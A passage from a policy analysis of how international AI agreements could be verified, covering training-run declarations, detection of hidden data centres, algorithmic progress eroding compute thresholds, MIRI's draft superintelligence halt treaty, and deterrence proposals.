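The biological convention fits the theory, but this is weak support because Vaynman and Volpe use biological weapons to illustrate it. The chemical convention is a harder test because states accepted inspections even though chemistry is deeply integrated into industry, as the thousands of declared plants show. The theory can explain this if chemical weapons are easier than biological ones to distinguish from civilian uses. A military stockpile may run to hundreds of tonnes and needs munitions to deliver it, and inspectors can look for listed chemicals that have few peaceful uses.

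Syria only partly fits this pattern. The verification regime eliminated the bulky, declared stocks and factories, while chlorine, which has many legitimate uses, remained available as a weapon. But Syrian forces also used sarin, a nerve agent that is easy to distinguish from ordinary industrial products. Inspectors failed to find it because the government lied about its programme and restricted their access.

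The theory also explains little about timing and domestic politics. The physical properties of biotechnology did not change in July 2001, when the Bush administration ended six years of talks. Daley accepts that disputes over commercial confidentiality, defence research and export controls helped defeat the protocol, but argues that the technology made those disputes harder to settle. This is plausible, but comparing two conventions with different histories cannot show how much each cause contributed.

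### When to go without

A ban without verification makes most sense when a state would keep to it even if a rival cheated. The United States had renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention, and kept a nuclear deterrent. Soviet cheating was dangerous, but it did not make the United States regret giving up weapons it had already decided it could do without. The convention also gave other governments a legal basis for condemning the Soviet programme once they learned of it.

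Few governments would see advanced AI that way if they expected it to bring a lasting advantage, so an unverified ban would be much harder for them to accept. Verification would also be difficult. Daley places large AI computing clusters somewhere between silos and fermenters. Like silos, they are large and visible, but one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence agencies and the military. Unless designers can limit what inspectors learn, checking one training run could expose all of that work.

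## Declaring large training runs: what the regime would have to catch

The mildest AI agreement that would still need inspectors would only require governments to report their largest training runs. In Daley's test case of such an agreement, the United States and China would each declare in advance any run above a compute threshold and let the other monitor it. Either country could train a model of any size, but the agreement would forbid undeclared runs above the threshold.

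### Warning instead of a limit

Such an agreement is meant to give each government warning before its rival trains a far more capable model. A government that finds out too late may have to mobilise its own companies in an emergency. Advance notice would make such surprises rarer and less damaging. Daley concedes that the agreement would be weaker than a cap on AI capabilities, but it would not require either country to stop developing AI.

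In his design, national law would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large chip clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat under joint control would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence pointed to a violation, the secretariat would ask for access to the site. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant violation and what the consequences would be.

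The bargain makes sense only if both countries expect to keep developing AI and neither believes a small, temporary lead will become a lasting monopoly. Each must also expect to lose more from a sudden emergency race than it could gain by hiding a run. If a large lead did bring lasting dominance, the trailing country would still want warning, but the leader would have little reason to give it. Daley assumes a shared interest without trying to prove it exists. His two-country version also leaves out the other states that host chips and cloud services, whose cooperation a real regime would need.

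The regime would succeed at detection if it found a large undeclared run while the run was still under way and the other government could still respond. It would succeed in its effect on behaviour if both governments kept declaring their runs and neither sped up its own programme because of a rumour about the other's. Its effect on danger is harder to judge. If a declared run produced a dangerous model, the agreement would have worked as designed, but its only benefit would be giving the other government some months to prepare.

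### What inspectors would check

Baker and colleagues set out four claims for a verifier to check, and Daley's agreement needs three of them: declared runs are what the state says they are, the state has accounted for all computing in its known data centres, and there are no hidden data centres. The fourth, that models have certain required properties, mostly doesn't apply because the agreement sets no standards for models.

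The regime is only about as strong as its weakest check, so spending more on monitoring declared runs adds little protection while hidden data centres remain hard to find. A violator could also split a large run between a declared site and a hidden one, so Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, with each check looking for violations half the size of the one the agreement forbids.

They describe six "layers", or ways of gathering the evidence. In its full form, each layer could cover every claim on its own, so a regime with several layers would have backups.

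| Layer | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The chips sign a record of the programs and data they have run | Present features are probably breakable, and flawed chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined record samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
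| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, from which analysts estimate how much computing took place | The estimates are imprecise, and the regime may need millions of sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through protected contacts with inspectors | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
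| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted communications and cyber operations | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could begin with little preparation. The three technical layers could probably be circumvented until researchers solved many problems. Most of those problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025, according to Baker and colleagues. Replacing insecure chips could also be very expensive. At $30,000 each, 4 million Nvidia H100s would cost $120 billion.

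Secrecy is hard to keep when many people are involved. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for the first version of Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 0.5% chance of exposing a secret run, there would be a 76% chance that at least one would expose it. With 50 people, the chance would be 22%. Real employees' decisions are not independent, since the same patriotism or fear may keep all of them quiet. Baker and colleagues expect that AI systems will take over some of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could talk.

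### How much is possible today

Harack, Trager and colleagues compare several kinds of AI agreement in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. Their ratings are as follows.

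| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
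| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Daley's agreement belongs with the regulation of data centres, so by this assessment governments could not verify it today. The main difficulty is proving what a computer has done without showing the data to a rival. Harack and colleagues propose a method that starts with a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from a set of data. The code does not reveal the data, but the owner can later use it to prove that the data have not changed.

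A data centre would produce such codes for the programs and data it ran. Its operator would later bring the originals to a neutral data centre that both governments had built and were guarding. Computers there would confirm that the originals matched the codes, test whether the run had followed the rules, and release only the results of these checks.

Some leading chips already have security features that could produce the codes, although Baker and colleagues doubt that these would withstand a determined state. Special networking equipment could produce the codes instead. Harack and colleagues think governments might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside the chips would take several years. They acknowledge that it is still unknown how hard it would be to install the networking equipment on a large scale,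 how much it would cost and how long it would take.

The paper's "yes" for data centres applies most clearly to sites that inspectors know about, because both technical methods need inspectors to examine the hardware. To discourage undeclared sites, the paper treats what states can find out themselves, through satellites and intelligence operations, as crucial. This is also where the regime may be weakest.

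### Finding a hidden data centre

*How to Catch a GPU* examines which part of a verification regime would fail first if dangerous models came to need less computing power. Chips in a monitored building stay monitored even if a violation requires only a few of them. New chips come from so few factories that governments could track them from production onwards. Finding hidden data centres is the difficult part, because a smaller one looks more like an ordinary building and there are more such buildings to rule out.

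The paper puts the limit of reliable detection at roughly 10,000 H100 chips, which draw about 10 megawatts. In one open test, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. This is a single small study. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state does try to hide sites, the paper concludes that observers cannot rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

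The number of candidate sites grows quickly as the minimum size falls. Estimates cited in the paper put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for analysts to examine one by one. For those above 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 chips, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. Many ordinary businesses also use that much electricity.

Sales records provide another check. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that much of the rest can also be traced, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. A secret cluster of 10,000 chips would need only 1% of these.

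Human sources may be the best way to narrow this gap early on. Scher and Thiergart rate spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible within a year. If governments also tracked new chips reliably, they would need to search for hidden ones mainly at the start of the agreement, because the hidden stock could no longer grow.

### How long a secret run would take

A regime meant to give warning has to find a secret run before it finishes. Suppose the 10,000 chips from the earlier example form a hidden cluster. They reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 290 days. If monitors have an independent 10% chance of finding the cluster each month, they have about a 63% chance of finding it before the run ends. If better algorithms then cut the computation needed for the same model to a third, the run would take about 96 days, and the chance of catching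 it in time would fall to about 28%.

This change could undo deterrence. In the earlier example, deterrence required the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response to exceed 25%. If governments respond to half of the violations they detect, that product is about 31% for the longer run and 14% for the shorter one.

If the other government also needs two months to respond, monitors must find the cluster at least two months before the run ends. The chance of this is about 55% for the 290-day run but only 12% for the 96-day run.

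Using more chips would also shorten the run. A cluster of 40,000 chips would finish 10^26 FLOP in about 72 days, so monitors would need a 34% chance of finding the run each month to keep a 63% chance of catching it before it ends. A site that large should be easier to find, but nobody has shown that it would be that much easier.

However, monitors might notice the site before the run begins. If six months of construction carried the same 10% monthly risk of discovery, the chance of catching the violator would rise to about 80% for the 290-day run and 62% for the 96-day run. This extra time would help only the first time the violator used a new site.

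The 10% is an assumption, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. It would also vary by country. A state with many data centres and tight control over its employees could hide a cluster more easily than one with few data centres and a free press.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

The computation needed for a given level of performance could quickly fall to a third. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, draws on a 2024 estimate that it halves every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' capabilities with their release dates and training computation, and its central estimate is a sixfold reduction each year. For the models with the most efficient algorithms, the estimate is ninefold, with a range of three to 40.

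The table applies some of these rates to the 10^26 FLOP run on 10,000 hidden chips, with the same 10% chance of discovery each month.

| Yearly reduction in computation needed | Time until a third is enough | Length of the secret run after one year | Chance of catching that run before it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 22 months | 5.3 months | 43% |
| 2.7 times | 13 months | 3.5 months | 31% |
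| 6 times | 7 months | 1.6 months | 15% |
| 9 times | 6 months | 1.1 months | 11% |
| 40 times | 4 months | 1 week | 2% |

The rows differ only in the pace of algorithmic progress, yet after one year the regime might catch nearly half of such runs or almost none. The highest rate is at the edge of a very uncertain range, so it would be a poor basis for a treaty. But even at 2.7 times a year, the chance of catching the run falls by half within a year.

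Past progress was also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the training run. Over ten years, large runs may have become about 22,000 times more efficient, but runs of around 10^16 FLOP perhaps only 20 times. At 2023 levels of computing, the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounted for 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A threshold might therefore remain useful for years and then become obsolete within months.

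The computation needed to train a dangerous model falls each year, so a threshold has to start well below today's requirement to remain useful until the next review. If that requirement is 10^26 FLOP and the parties review the threshold every year, they should start no higher than about 4 × 10^25 if the requirement falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, or 1.7 × 10^25 if it falls by a factor of six. With reviews every two years, those limits are about 1.4 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^24. Frequent reviews allow a higher threshold, which spares more ordinary research from inspection, but they also give each government more chances to renegotiate the agreement or block a change. The parties could reduce this problem by letting the threshold fall on a fixed schedule unless both agreed to stop it.

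This arithmetic assumes we know how much computation a dangerous model needs, but proposals differ on that. *How to Catch a GPU* compares four proposals that would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. That thousandfold difference equals about four years of algorithmic progress if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or about seven years if it improves 2.7-fold a year.

Lowering the threshold only helps if monitors can find the smaller runs it covers. Once a dangerous model needs only 10^25 FLOP, 1,000 hidden chips could train it in about 290 days, at a site much too small for satellites to detect reliably. If such a model initially needs 10^26 FLOP, the requirement would fall to 10^25 in about 28 months if it shrinks by a factor of 2.7 each year, or in about 15 months if it shrinks by a factor of six. After that, the regime would depend increasingly on chip records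 and human sources.

Baker and colleagues accept that no regime can indefinitely prevent violations that use a fixed amount of computing, because chips are also becoming faster and more numerous. They would use verification to watch the most advanced models, so that governments could prepare defences before the same capabilities spread. If the defences needed more time, governments could restrict chip production or compute-intensive experiments with new algorithms, though Baker and colleagues consider this costly.

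Future progress could also be faster than historical rates. Tadepalli models a feedback loop in which AI systems help to improve AI. In 49% of simulations based on recent data, progress keeps accelerating without additional chips or human researchers. Tadepalli calls this outcome plausible but uncertain, and the model leaves out some bottlenecks, such as the computing needed for experiments. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

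Governments setting a threshold would have the same difficulty. Companies keep many of their best algorithms secret, so one country may learn that the threshold is obsolete well before the other does. A sensible agreement would let either party call an early review if tests of new models showed that developers needed much less computation than expected.

### When the evidence is unclear

Monitors will often find something suspicious without being able to prove a violation. A site may use more electricity than its declared work seems to need, or an employee may report a rumour. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for clarification. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the verifier could concentrate inspections and interviews on the suspicious site, then ask to use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, it could demand that the state switch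 off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.

They also consider partial penalties. Without such penalties, a state could commit a series of violations, each too ambiguous to punish, that together amounted to a serious one. But partial penalties would sometimes punish an innocent state, which weakens deterrence as false alarms do.

Going through these steps in order may take too long. Suppose clarification takes two weeks, a focused investigation six weeks, and negotiations over wider access another month, for a total of about 12 weeks. Even if monitors had become suspicious in the first week, the 96-day run would be over, or nearly over, by the end of the process. The 290-day run would still have more than six months left. As runs become shorter, the verifier has to demand a pause earlier and on weaker evidence, so more of the pauses will interrupt legitimate work.

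A pause can show that nobody is breaking the rules at a declared site, but a cluster the verifier doesn't know about would keep running. To find hidden clusters, the parties need the right to inspect undeclared sites quickly, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has shown that states may be reluctant to use such a right.

The verifier may also have to establish whether a government, a company or a cloud provider's customer was responsible for a violation. Baker and colleagues propose that providers and host governments be required to report violations on their computers or in their territory. A government that promptly reported a violation would probably not be behind it, while silence would suggest it was involved. This inference is reasonable only if the government had a real chance of noticing the violation first.

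### What the declarations would miss

Even if the regime caught every undeclared run above the threshold, some dangers would remain, because runs below it are legal. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming processors have about as much computing power as 33 H100 chips, so a regime that tried to control tens of AI chips would also have to monitor consumer hardware. Runs below the threshold are tolerable as long as the most dangerous models still need runs above it, which depends on how well the parties keep the threshold up to date.

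Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training run by training it further on particular tasks or letting it do more computing each time it answers a question. Daley points out that the second method can add new capabilities without any training run to declare. One proposal covered by *How to Catch a GPU* sets a separate limit for further training, at a tenth of its limit for complete runs. A warning agreement could similarly require separate declarations for large amounts of further training, but computing used to answer questions is harder to cover because ordinary customers pay for it too.

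A model trained before the agreement began would need no declaration either. Each party could list its existing models at the start, but inspectors would have little chance of confirming that the list was complete, since a finished model is a set of files that takes up very little space. This gap is most serious in the first years and shrinks if new models overtake the old ones, unless developers find ways to make the old ones much more capable.

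Theft and open release spread a model to people who never trained it. An agreement between two governments can tolerate this gap, because both would still have received their warning if a Chinese company declared a run and published the resulting model, or if someone stole a declared American one. Declaring runs does little to protect anyone from terrorists or criminals who obtain the model. Reducing that danger would take better security at AI companies and rules about what they may release.

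Late detection is different because the regime was supposed to prevent it. Daley writes that finding a prohibited run after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". A government can dismantle the data centre and still keep the model, whereas inspectors who find undeclared uranium can remove it. He therefore wants monitoring during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and graduated consequences such as extra inspections or the loss of market access. A regime that regularly found runs too late might still deter some violations, but it would fail at the task the two countries created it to do.

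### Secrecy and assurance

To confirm that a run stayed within its declared size, a monitor may need to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected, how busy they were and what they were running. This information could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Chemical and biological inspections involve a similar trade-off between transparency and security. Daley's main claim is that in AI, trying to solve one part of the problem can make another part worse.

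A government that fears espionage will restrict the data it provides. The other government then becomes less certain that its rival is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting it requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage.

Progress in AI can speed up this loop. Software that recognises a forbidden training run can also reveal other things in the same records. A series of routine reports might show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and interruptions might show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use, even a narrow report could reveal when a new model is due. A government must also consider what future AI systems might extract from records that its rival has stored. Better monitoring technology can therefore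 make an agreement harder to reach.

Daley's answer is "filterability", a design requirement that the evidence of a state's compliance be technically and institutionally separable from everything else inspectors might learn. The inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, so that it does not have to rely on their promise to ignore the rest. Designers would have to test how much information leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data.

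A pass-or-fail test reveals one bit of information, but 1,000 data centres each reporting one result a day would produce 365,000 bits a year, or about 46 kilobytes. Baker and colleagues warn that even kilobytes of output could leak algorithms or small amounts of training data. A verifier would have to design its tests to extract these secrets, and honest tests would reveal much less. The inspected state therefore has to be able to limit the number of tests and examine what they do.

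Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre to meet this requirement. If it worked, it would weaken Daley's loop, because it would reduce both the uncertainty and the espionage. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers the approach unproven against a hostile government. A technical filter also cannot control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

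The loop is a plausible argument based on the history of arms control, but no AI regime exists to test it on. Its effect would probably be strongest whenever the threshold is reviewed. Each reduction would bring smaller data centres and more ordinary research under inspection, exposing more secrets. Keeping the threshold high would limit this exposure but let more of the dangerous models go undeclared.

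Daley proposes that governments, AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists begin joint tests before negotiating positions become fixed. They would measure what each monitoring system can detect, what confidential information it reveals and how quickly it gives warning. The testers would agree beforehand on the kinds of cheating to simulate, disclose who paid for the work and publish the uncertainty in their results, but keep successful evasion methods secret. The tests could also replace the assumed 10% monthly chance of discovery with a measured one. Negotiators would still have to decide whether that chance was high enough, but anyone who demanded more access would need evidence that the access would improve detection.

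## A halt to superintelligence: when one missed violation may be too many

An agreement to declare large training runs would let each country train whatever models it liked. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, wants governments to allow far less than that, because it believes superintelligence built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to keep anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely, which they think may take decades.

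The draft treaty defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, or reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The draft therefore restricts the large amounts of computing and the research into better methods that a developer would need to build one.

### The limits

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
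|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training a new model | Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Keeping AI chips together or networked | More than the computing power of 16 H100 chips | Only in declared and monitored facilities |

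The ban starts at about a third of the computing that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues set this limit below the level they expect to be dangerous with today's algorithms, because better algorithms could make less computing dangerous. The treaty's technical body could exempt work it considers safe, such as training for self-driving cars or medical technology.

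Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. A small group could therefore secretly cross the lower limit, but crossing the higher one would be impractical.

Research restrictions close the other route to more capable models. They cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over scattered sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make those chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

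### Finding every cluster

Governments would have 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit, move it to a declared facility if necessary, and register it. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay in place and keep running existing models under supervision. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards and approve every transfer. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

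A separate schedule puts the largest clusters first and, despite the 120-day deadline, allows two years for finding the smallest.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time needed to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for bringing it under monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines closely match the time each cluster would need to cross the forbidden threshold, much as the IAEA's detection goals roughly match the time needed to make bomb parts. If a cluster began training on the first day, monitors who met these deadlines would find it just before it broke the ban.

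Meeting them would be hard. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. *How to Catch a GPU* was less optimistic about finding even clusters of 10,000 chips or more if a state tried to hide them.

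### Who may inspect, and who may attack

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could act only by consensus. The technical body below it would coordinate inspections and maintain the list of approved training methods. In an emergency its director could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

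A state accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. If the Council then ordered a challenge inspection, the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, much faster than the 24 days the Iran deal allowed for a dispute over access. But the consensus rule has no exception for a Council member under suspicion, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it.

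The draft compensates for this in two ways. Both countries would run their own verification with their own intelligence services, and would receive everything the technical body learned. Any member could also take "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. These range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not use the attack to annex territory or force regime change. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the action but would not have to approve it beforehand.

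A state could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. It would remain a possible target afterwards.

The halt would end when AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions but don't settle on a test. Researchers should have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), and experts should agree that the methods would work for superintelligence. Governments should also have strong controls against misuse and a jointly monitored project to build the system cautiously. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

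### Why an average says little

Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons outside it. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could permanently end human control, a halt with four such exceptions would have failed completely.

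Under a halt to superintelligence, the usual measures of compliance are of little use because the outcome depends on the most capable project that nobody stops in time. Closing 99 small illegal projects would not make up for missing a large one. If 190 of 191 states kept the agreement, the compliance rate would be 99.5% no matter what the last state was building.

Small chances of failure also add up. Suppose the regime has a 95% chance of stopping each serious attempt, and ten independent attempts occur while it is in force. The chance that at least one succeeds is 40%. To reduce that to 1%, the regime would need a 99.9% chance of stopping each attempt. A 1% chance of failure each year becomes 26% over 30 years, while a 0.1% chance becomes 3%. A longer halt gives alignment researchers more time but requires a lower yearly failure rate to keep the total risk the same.

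This standard requires monitors to catch significant violations, meaning those that could lead to superintelligence, but not every violation. Training a model with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP would break the rules without necessarily being dangerous, so the regime could miss many such runs and still succeed. The margin between the legal limit and the dangerous level protects against these smaller failures, but nobody knows how wide it is because nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would need.

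### The risks the draft accepts

Some ways to violate or get around the halt would remain. Scher and colleagues knowingly accept most of them, because closing them either is impossible or would require measures that governments would refuse.

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of these, and no treaty could recall them. The draft lets people keep using them and limits only further training. Scher and colleagues thought this acceptable because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Newer models are more capable, so that judgement needs rechecking before anyone adopts the draft. If a model could do much of the research itself, governments would have to monitor what people used it for. Scher and colleagues expect such monitoring to be more invasive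 and perhaps impossible.

The 16-chip limit exempts small clusters. Scher and colleagues chose it partly because very few individuals own that much computing, so the rule would spare hobbyists, and partly because smaller clusters are increasingly difficult for inspectors to find. Members would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice someone assembling a larger cluster from loose chips.

Keeping monitored chips in use is also risky because a government could expel the inspectors and start training at once. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would rather keep the benefits of existing AI and rely on monitoring and enforcement to prevent a breakout. The negotiators of the Iran deal made a similar choice when they left Iran with centrifuges.

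Military and intelligence data centres could also receive less intrusive inspections. The major powers would probably not sign without this concession, but a government could plausibly hide a forbidden project in these facilities. When a regime's success depends on how capable the most advanced undetected project is, this may be a larger gap than thousands of unmonitored small clusters.

States outside the agreement are the remaining gap. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries halted without global enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Members would therefore deny outsiders AI chips and the equipment to make them, and could impose sanctions. Non-members could still rent computing in monitored data centres. These benefits and penalties are meant to bring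 nearly every country in, but according to the draft, a project outside the agreement could still defeat it.

### If the danger is smaller than MIRI thinks

Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, far below MIRI's own estimate. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, a minority of respondents (38%) saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks.

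Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10% risk is far more than governments accept in nuclear power and other industries. They add that a halt would reduce the risks of war, engineered pandemics and mass unemployment, so people who doubt the extinction argument might support it for other reasons. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, they cite a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but they concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government has the political will for one.

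We can see what the disagreement changes by assuming that someone will certainly build superintelligence without a halt, and that with a halt there is a 26% chance that someone builds it within 30 years.

| Chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe | Total risk without a halt | Total risk with a halt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 23% | 67 percentage points |
| 10% | 10% | 2.6% | 7.4 percentage points |
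| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.026% | 0.074 percentage points |

The halt removes about three quarters of the risk in every row, but how much it is worth giving up for that reduction differs from row to row. A 7-point reduction in the chance of extinction would justify enormous sacrifices, but someone who believes the bottom row could reasonably object to decades without better medical or scientific AI. The comparison also assumes that a secret project would be no more dangerous than an open one, although a hurried team hiding from inspectors might well take less care.

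The phrase "not even once" therefore cannot be taken literally as a rule for how much verification is enough. That would require destroying every AI chip, which the draft rejects because of what people would lose. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders may one day have to compare the risk of a covert project under the halt with the risk of ending the halt and building superintelligence themselves. Such a comparison allows some chance of failure under the halt.

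### Progress that inspectors cannot see

If algorithms kept improving, the limits would have to keep falling. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a single H100 could do the work of 16 of today's in about two and a half years, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

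The research ban is meant to address this problem, though its proposers say they are "not excited" about it. If the ban worked perfectly, the limits could stay where they are. If it only slowed the yearly improvement from a factor of three to a factor of 1.2, the drop from 16 chips to one would still take about 15 years, but the halt might have to last for decades.

Verifying such a ban would require monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred people may be critical to developing the most advanced models. Inspectors could interview them, keep track of where they work and station auditors in organisations whose research is hard to distinguish from the forbidden kind. They could also look for the results of forbidden research. An unfamiliar method in a declared training run would suggest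 that someone had done such research, and tests of newly trained models would show whether the same amount of computing now produced more capable models.

These checks suit large organisations better than small groups. The authors admit that a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and common hardware. They argue that most researchers want to stay within the law, and that ending publication and funding would hamper those who don't. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* lends some support, finding that efficiency gains were far greater for large training runs than for small ones. If that holds for future methods, researchers confined to a few chips would find it harder to make progress, though a discovery could still make small-scale training much more powerful.

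MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of its verification research acknowledges that better algorithms and scattered training would also make indirect monitoring of data centres harder to secure against cheating. According to the draft, tamper-resistant chips could take another two to five years.

### Powers that could be abused

A government that can locate every large computer and question AI researchers could use those powers for other purposes. It might punish political opponents under the pretext of enforcing the research ban, or deny rivals computing power for commercial reasons. The draft also suggests that penalties for forbidden research may need to be severe. At the international level, two governments would control which models anyone could train and which countries could have AI chips. Most states would have to accept limits they had no vote on, and they would lose their large clusters if they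 left.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse. They argue that the alternative is worse because, if anyone could control the first superintelligence, between one and ten people might do so and could use it to seize lasting power. They also point out that governments already conduct surveillance, inspect nuclear facilities and restrict nuclear research.

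The argument about concentrated power is strong if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. If superintelligence is distant or impossible, the halt would create inspection powers without preventing anything worse. Precedents show that governments can exercise such powers, but they are poor evidence that governments will not abuse them.

The draft includes several safeguards. Chips can remain private property, and foreign inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training facility. The home state may observe interviews with its researchers. Governments would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. Each Council member could veto the technical body's decisions, and a conference of all members would review the agreement every three years.

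Most of these safeguards protect the United States and China from each other. They do less for a third country if Washington and Beijing agree, because the review conference cannot overrule the Council. Adding members to the Council would spread control, but under the consensus rule each new member could block inspections. Suspending a member's veto while it is under suspicion would improve detection but weaken its protection against politically motivated inspections. The proposal keeps the Council small so that it can respond quickly.

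Sharing information has a similar drawback. Because the technical body must pass everything on to the two leading powers, neither has to trust the body's summaries. But a French or Indian company that opened its records to inspectors would also open them to American and Chinese officials. This conflicts with Daley's principle of separating evidence of compliance from everything else inspectors might learn.

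### Deterrence in place of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a voluntary halt to fail because armies want the dangerous capabilities it would forbid. They argue that without verification, each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. They propose relying on "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a form of deterrence modelled on the nuclear standoff. A country that tries to gain lasting dominance through AI, or risks losing control of it, should expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. They believe the great powers are already in roughly this position.

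Rivals would begin by spying on the project. They could then sabotage it covertly, for example by corrupting its training data, and move on to open cyberattacks against cooling systems or power plants. If these failed, they might bomb the data centre or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

They would count a stalemate as success. No country would gain a monopoly on power, superintelligence would arrive later, and ordinary AI services and less threatening development could continue. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades, and hope that growing wealth and better relations would eventually let countries develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision and share the benefits. They favour limiting the risk of losing control to close to three in a million, the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for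 the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

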